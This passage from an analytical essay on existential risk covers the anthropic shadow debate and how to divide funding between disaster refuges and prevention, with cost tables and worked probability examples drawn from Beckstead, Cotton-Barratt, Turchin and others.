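All of these cases come from a world in which humanity survived. If the false alarm of 1979 had led to a war that killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it as a failure of arms control. People who estimate a risk from their own history might therefore underestimate it, as would someone who judged the danger of motor racing by interviewing only retired drivers.

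Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the anthropic shadow in a 2010 paper in *Risk Analysis*. Let *P* be the chance that a certain catastrophe strikes in some period, and *Q* the chance that, if it does, people will still exist afterwards to study it. Among all the possible histories that contain people at the end, the share in which the catastrophe happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

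If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, the share is about 9 per cent. Most survivors would find no catastrophe in their past, and might conclude that it was five or six times less likely than it was. If *Q* is zero, survivors would never find a catastrophe in their past, however likely it had been.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that there are catastrophes people could never discover in their past, but denies that this biases estimates drawn from history.

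The formula is correct, but it leaves out the evidence from survival. People are less likely to survive in a dangerous world, so the fact that anyone is alive is evidence for a safer one. The chance that people survive and find a clean record is 1 − *P*, which doesn't depend on *Q*. A clean record is therefore equally strong evidence for a low *P* whether or not the catastrophe would have killed everyone. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad should suspect that the soldiers meant to miss, even though he could not have observed any other outcome.

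A defender of the shadow can reply that people should take their own existence for granted before they look at the record. The relevant chance is then (1 − *P*) / (1 − *P* + *PQ*), which is 1 for every *P* below 1 when *Q* is zero, so they can learn nothing from the record. But by the same reasoning, the prisoner could not learn anything either, which seems wrong.

On Thomas's view, our survival so far is evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Suppose someone in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, thought the yearly chance of a war that would kill everyone was equally likely to be 3 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Humanity would have about a 10 per cent chance of lasting 77 years in the first case and 93 per cent in the second. By 2026, that person should have lowered the probability of the 3 per cent rate from 50 per cent to about 9 per cent. On the strongest version of the shadow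 argument, that probability would still be 50 per cent.

However, seventy-seven years is a short record, even without any bias. If the true risk were 0.5 per cent a year, humanity would have had a 68 per cent chance of surviving this long, so its survival is only weak evidence against that figure. Yet a risk of 0.5 per cent a year adds up to almost 40 per cent over a century.

The shadow matters less for disasters that leave many people alive. If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 90 per cent, survivors who looked only at their own record would put *P* at about 47 per cent, which is only slightly too low. The collapse of the ozone layer or a large outbreak of weaponised anthrax would have left plenty of witnesses, so their absence from history is fairly good evidence that they were unlikely. Nobody has yet made mirror bacteria, so there is no record to correct.

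## How to divide effort between refuges and prevention

A refuge that works can still be a poor use of money, because the same money might have prevented the disaster. The fifth premise of the escape argument is that a refuge is worth its cost compared with prevention. Testing this premise requires a way to compare a shelter with, say, a vaccine factory.

### Three chances to stop a disaster

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection against disasters into three successive layers. Prevention is meant to stop a disaster from starting, response to stop it from growing until it is global, and resilience to stop a global disaster from killing everyone or leaving survivors who can never recover. Refuges belong mainly to resilience, the last layer.

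The chance of extinction is the chance that the disaster starts, times the chance that it then becomes global, times the chance that it then kills everyone. If these are 20, 10 and 10 per cent, the chance of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. Halving any one of the three lowers it to 1 in 1,000, so a refuge that halves the last factor reduces the risk of extinction as much as a treaty that halves the first.

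Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which factor they can halve the most times for their money. Suppose a shelter costing $20 billion halves the last factor, but halving it again would cost $100 billion because the best site is taken and the easy problems are solved. Halving the chance that the disaster starts costs $50 billion. A funder with $20 billion should build the shelter. One with $70 billion should build it and then pay for prevention, which cuts the risk to a quarter. The same reduction would cost $120 billion with shelters alone. The paper therefore recommends spending on all three layers, but only when the budget is fairly large.

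The advice changes when a factor is close to 100 per cent and nobody can do much about it. The paper's example is a large asteroid, which does global damage as soon as it lands, so money for the middle layer would be wasted. A hostile superintelligence may be a similar case for the last layer. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, a 50 per cent chance of then causing a global catastrophe and a 98 per cent chance of then killing everyone, or 4.9 per cent in all. If refuges can't lower the 98 per cent, money spent on them is wasted and only the first two factors are worth working on. But if they lowered it to just 93 per cent, the total risk would fall by a quarter of a percentage point, more than the whole risk from the disaster in the first example. The case for refuges against AI therefore depends heavily on whether they would have no effect or a small one, which nobody can measure.

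Whether a refuge can change the last factor depends on how the disaster reaches people. A disease has to be carried to them, so it may miss an isolated community. Dust from an asteroid impact would ruin harvests for some years, but people in a self-sufficient shelter could wait for the sky to clear. A poison spread through the whole atmosphere would be everywhere on Earth that people could live, and for such dangers Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest settling other planets some day. A killer deliberately trying to reach everybody is harder to escape than any of these, because he can work out in advance where the survivors will hide.

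### What a new refuge would add

Some people would probably survive most disasters without any new refuge, and Beckstead asks how much a purpose-built one would add. At least nine countries have government bunkers, and there is a private market for shelters, in addition to the submarines, Swiss bunkers and uncontacted peoples on his list. One American company, Radius Engineering, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, some designed to keep their owners alive for up to five years. Another, Vivos, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places by November 2012, and intended to store a year's food as well as sperm and eggs.

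The warning of a missile attack might be too short for anyone to get inside these places, and some would hold too few women to rebuild a population on their own. Mount Weather, an American government bunker, was originally for men only, and women had only recently begun to serve on American submarines when Beckstead was writing. Even so, a new refuge makes a difference only if a disaster kills or disables everyone outside it and spares the people inside. Beckstead checks each kind of proposed catastrophe to see how many could do that.

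| Kind of disaster | Examples | What a new refuge would add |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, runaway replicators, physics experiments that destroy the planet | Almost nothing, since its occupants would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Almost nothing, since plenty of people would be left |
| Very long damage to the environment | Climate change, a nearby supernova | Little, since the occupants could not come out |
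| A period of intense destruction | Engineered pandemic, cobalt bombs | Perhaps the only survivors |
| Global food crisis | Nuclear winter, asteroid, supervolcano | Food that nobody else can take |
| Social collapse | Very severe war or pandemic | A group that is already organised |

The case for a refuge would be strongest if a disaster killed everyone outside it. Beckstead finds only two candidates, a cobalt bomb and an engineered pandemic. A cobalt bomb is a hypothetical nuclear weapon with a casing that turns into radioactive cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. The radioactivity would take about 53 years to fall to a thousandth of its initial level, far longer than the food in existing bunkers would last. But no one is publicly known to have built such a bomb, and its dust would probably spread too unevenly to kill everybody. An engineered pandemic is easier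 to imagine, but for only the refuge's occupants to survive, someone would also have to infect more than a hundred isolated peoples, perhaps by spraying them from aircraft or by using a germ that animals carry.

Nuclear war is missing from that row because many people would survive its immediate effects without a refuge. Beckstead cites a 1979 American government study, which estimated that an all-out exchange would kill 35 to 77 per cent of Americans and 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population within 30 days. The famine afterwards is the greater threat to the species, but a refuge's stores would be tiny compared with the world's remaining grain, livestock and fish. A refuge could still help if it were secret. If the remaining food could feed some people but not all, the survivors might fight over it or share it so evenly that everyone starved. A hidden refuge would avoid both outcomes,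 but so might a remote community of survivalists or, as Beckstead points out, an armed gang that seized a grain elevator.

After a social collapse, most farms, houses and mines would remain, and a refuge would hold only a small fraction of the world's farmers and hunters. The refuge's advantage is that its people would be together with food and tools, while other survivors might be scattered and unable to find each other.

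Beckstead doubts that a refuge would ever contain the sole survivors, and is somewhat doubtful that it would be crucial to recovery. He conjectures that the money would do more good in ordinary biosecurity and nuclear security, in wider stocks of food and skills, or in testing ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster. The last two strengthen resilience without a refuge, so someone who thinks resilience is neglected need not conclude that humanity should build refuges.

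### Replies to Beckstead

Jebari's main reason for building shelters was that they might help against disasters nobody has foreseen. Beckstead replies that the known disasters nearly all turn out to be too large, too small or of the wrong kind, and that unforeseen ones probably would too. This is a reasonable guess, but a narrow band can still contain a good deal of risk. Ord puts unforeseen human-made hazards at 1 in 30 over the next century. If only one in twenty of those fell within the band, and a refuge saved humanity in half of these cases, it would remove a risk of 1 in 1,200, about as large as Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war. (His figure includes catastrophes that fall short of extinction, so this is somewhat generous.)

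Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, think even a 1 per cent better chance of survival is worth considering, and they dispute that refuges would make the difference in only a narrow range of disasters. Larger disasters are rarer, so most of those that would wipe out an unprepared humanity would be only just severe enough to do so. If a disaster ten times as severe is ten times as rare, and refuges let humanity withstand one ten times as severe as it could before, then refuges would save it from nine in ten of the disasters that would otherwise have been fatal. The argument works well for impacts and eruptions, which vary in size. It is much weaker for AI, which makes up most of the risk in Ord's table, because a hostile superintelligence isn't a larger version of something milder that people could sit out.

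Unlike almost all existing places, a purpose-built refuge can be isolated all the time. Baum and colleagues want people living in refuges continuously because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will come. Jebari's worry about empty bunkers also applies to billionaires' retreats in New Zealand, and Turchin and Green point out that the owner and his family could bring an infection with them by plane. The uncontacted peoples are isolated all the time, but they may be less likely to rebuild an industrial society. A permanently isolated, technically trained crew would be new, and it would probably matter most against an engineered disease.

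Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has argued for building refuges, adds that scientists could develop medical countermeasures inside one in relative safety. A refuge would then also be part of the response layer, because a vaccine developed there in time would help the billions of people outside. The refuge would therefore be useful even if the catastrophe didn't kill everyone else.

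### What the money buys

Prices for refuges are mostly rough guesses, and they cover very different things.

| Refuge | Cost | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years of dry food for 100 people on an inhabited island | About $1 million | Illustration, at $5 a kilogram delivered |
| Nuclear submarines adapted as refuges | $1 million to $100 billion, over eight stages | Turchin and Green, 2017, as given in Turchin, 2018 |
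| Sealed shelter with a permanent crew of 150 | $2 billion to $20 billion | Jebari, 2014: the price of a submarine, and ten times that |
| Moon colony of 80 people | $700 billion, plus running costs | Jebari, 2014 |
| Mars city of a million people | $100 billion to $10 trillion | Musk, as reported by Nick D and Rob S, 2019 |

Simpler shelters cost less than Jebari's. *bioweapons shelter project launch*, an announcement by people who hoped to build one, estimates that a refuge would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Independent describes an American builder whose smallest bomb shelters cost $20,000. The builder's larger sealed bunkers can supply filtered air for 30 days, which is useful in a war but far too short for a pandemic.

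An island is the cheapest refuge because most of it already exists. Turchin and Green warn that building an elaborate island refuge from scratch could be extremely expensive, and suggest storing seeds, books and data on the best islands instead. They favour Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean with about 45 people at a research station, some 3,000 sheep and no airport. A return trip by ship from Réunion takes 28 days. Kerguelen has no large trees, so survivors might never be able to leave unless they had stored the means to build a ship.

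Preventing extinction requires only one group that survives, and extra places add little once that group is large enough. A Mars colony of a million settlers would cost less per person than Jebari's shelter, at $100,000 to $10 million compared with $13 million to $133 million. But the lowest total estimate for Mars would pay for five shelters at Jebari's higher price. If each shelter independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all five failing would be 1 in 32. A reader of *help us make civilizational refuges happen* argues that a Mars colony would be many times more expensive than a refuge on Earth, not much safer, and far harder to rebuild from after most catastrophes, but expects each kind of project to provide lessons for the other.

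These comparisons count the whole cost of a settlement as spending on survival, which is unfair if somebody is going to build it anyway. Suppose a government spends $200 billion on a Moon base for science and prestige, and another $5 billion would stock it as a refuge, with spare parts, seeds and several years of food. Anyone deciding whether to add the refuge should compare its benefits with the extra $5 billion. Baum and colleagues use the term "piggybacking" for adding a refuge to a project built for other reasons.

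Refuges on Earth can also build on projects that serve other purposes. The station on Kerguelen exists for science, and Mars enthusiasts run a practice base on Devon Island in the Canadian Arctic. Turchin and Green would like to expand that base into a self-sustaining settlement, and argue that people who can't do this on Devon Island certainly won't do it on Mars. They also suggest paying for island refuges with tourism, or by selling places in humanity's "backup crew".

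Adding a refuge to a commercial or scientific base is a cheap way to get one that lasts a few years, but probably not a permanent one. Paying customers and visiting scientists want regular transport, which ruins the refuge's isolation. Self-sufficiency may also account for most of a refuge's expense, and it is what a commercial base has least reason to pay for. A mining company, for example, would rather import a spare part than learn to make it.

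### Plan A and Plan B

Turchin's Plan A is to prevent the catastrophe. Plan B is to survive it by making society more resilient, hiding on Earth or escaping into space. Plan C is to leave a record of humanity for whoever comes next, such as engraved discs and frozen DNA buried near the Moon's poles. Plan D covers very improbable ideas, like asking aliens for help. He separately lists bad plans, such as causing small catastrophes on purpose to stop progress.

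People should try Plan A first because it acts nearest the cause, which leaves time for Plan B if it fails. But they have to prepare both at once, since nobody can build a shelter after the epidemic has arrived. Turchin guesses that some version of Plan A, carried out alone, would have a 10 per cent chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe. He gives Plan B 1 per cent and Plan C less than 0.01 per cent.

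How to divide the money depends on what each plan costs as well as on these guesses. If the two plans succeed or fail independently, adding Plan B to Plan A raises the chance of success from 10 to 10.9 per cent. Plan B would then be good value if it cost less than about a tenth as much as Plan A, and Turchin accepts that some versions of it could be more cost-effective than prevention. He singles out old nuclear submarines, which would add no new danger. He thinks a Mars colony would be very expensive and fragile, and useful against very few risks.

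Plan A also carries risks that a submarine refuge doesn't. All of Turchin's versions end with much the same global system of surveillance and AI, able to stop every dangerous project on Earth. He recognises that such a system might become a dictatorship or make a catastrophic mistake itself. The milder measures that governments have used, such as phasing out CFCs, carry much less of this risk.

### Whose lives count

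Refuges and prevention can reduce the risk of extinction equally and still differ greatly in how many living people they save. In the earlier example of a disaster with factors of 20, 10 and 10 per cent, lowering the first factor to 18 per cent or the last to 9 per cent reduces the chance of extinction by the same amount, 1 in 5,000. But lowering the first factor also cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 2 to 1.8 per cent. If such a catastrophe kills four billion people on average, prevention saves eight million lives in expectation. A shelter for 150 people saves at most three in expectation, even if everyone in it survives every global catastrophe.

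Counting the lives of later generations can close this gap. Suppose ten trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Each plan then adds two billion expected lives by making extinction less likely, so the extra eight million lives that prevention saves hardly matter, and the cheaper plan is better. If Thorstad is right that a dangerous world has a short future, the number of future people might be nearer 50 billion, or five centuries with ten billion births in each. Each plan then adds ten million expected future lives, and prevention is worth nearly twice as much as the shelter. This is why Beckstead says that refuges have an unimpressive cost per life saved, but could have an impressive cost per future generation allowed to exist.

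*The Psychology of Existential Risk* describes the view that extinction would be bad mainly because everyone now alive would die, which makes it only slightly worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Someone who holds this view has good reason to pay for prevention but almost no reason to pay for a refuge. *Extinction of the human species* also supports prevention, but for a different reason. According to the paper, it is unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly end the species, but the harm they could do strongly justifies preventing them anyway. A civilisation that handled those threats well would also be better prepared for one that could kill everyone.

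Prevention deserves a still larger share of effort when the danger is a permanently ruined future rather than extinction. In the same example, the chance of a global catastrophe that leaves survivors is 1.8 per cent, nine times the chance of extinction. If one in ten of these catastrophes ended in permanent collapse or lasting tyranny, the chance of such an outcome would be 0.18 per cent, nearly as high as the chance of extinction. A refuge might help survivors rebuild after a collapse, and Rethink Priorities hopes it could also preserve humane and cosmopolitan values. But a refuge could do very little against a tyranny that already controls the world.

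Much of the work that lowers these risks doesn't target any one disaster. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a regional war, which may never threaten the species but makes it harder for governments to cooperate against threats that do. They compare this with the deadliest accident in aviation, in which two planes collided on a runway at Tenerife in 1977. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted so many flights to Tenerife that planes were taxiing on the runway.

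Someone who fears tyranny more than extinction has reason to be careful with prevention too, because the strongest versions of Plan A would build the means of control that a tyrant needs. To that person, air filters, vaccine factories and stored food look better than global surveillance. A few modest refuges also look better to them than to most people, because refuges give nobody power over anyone outside.
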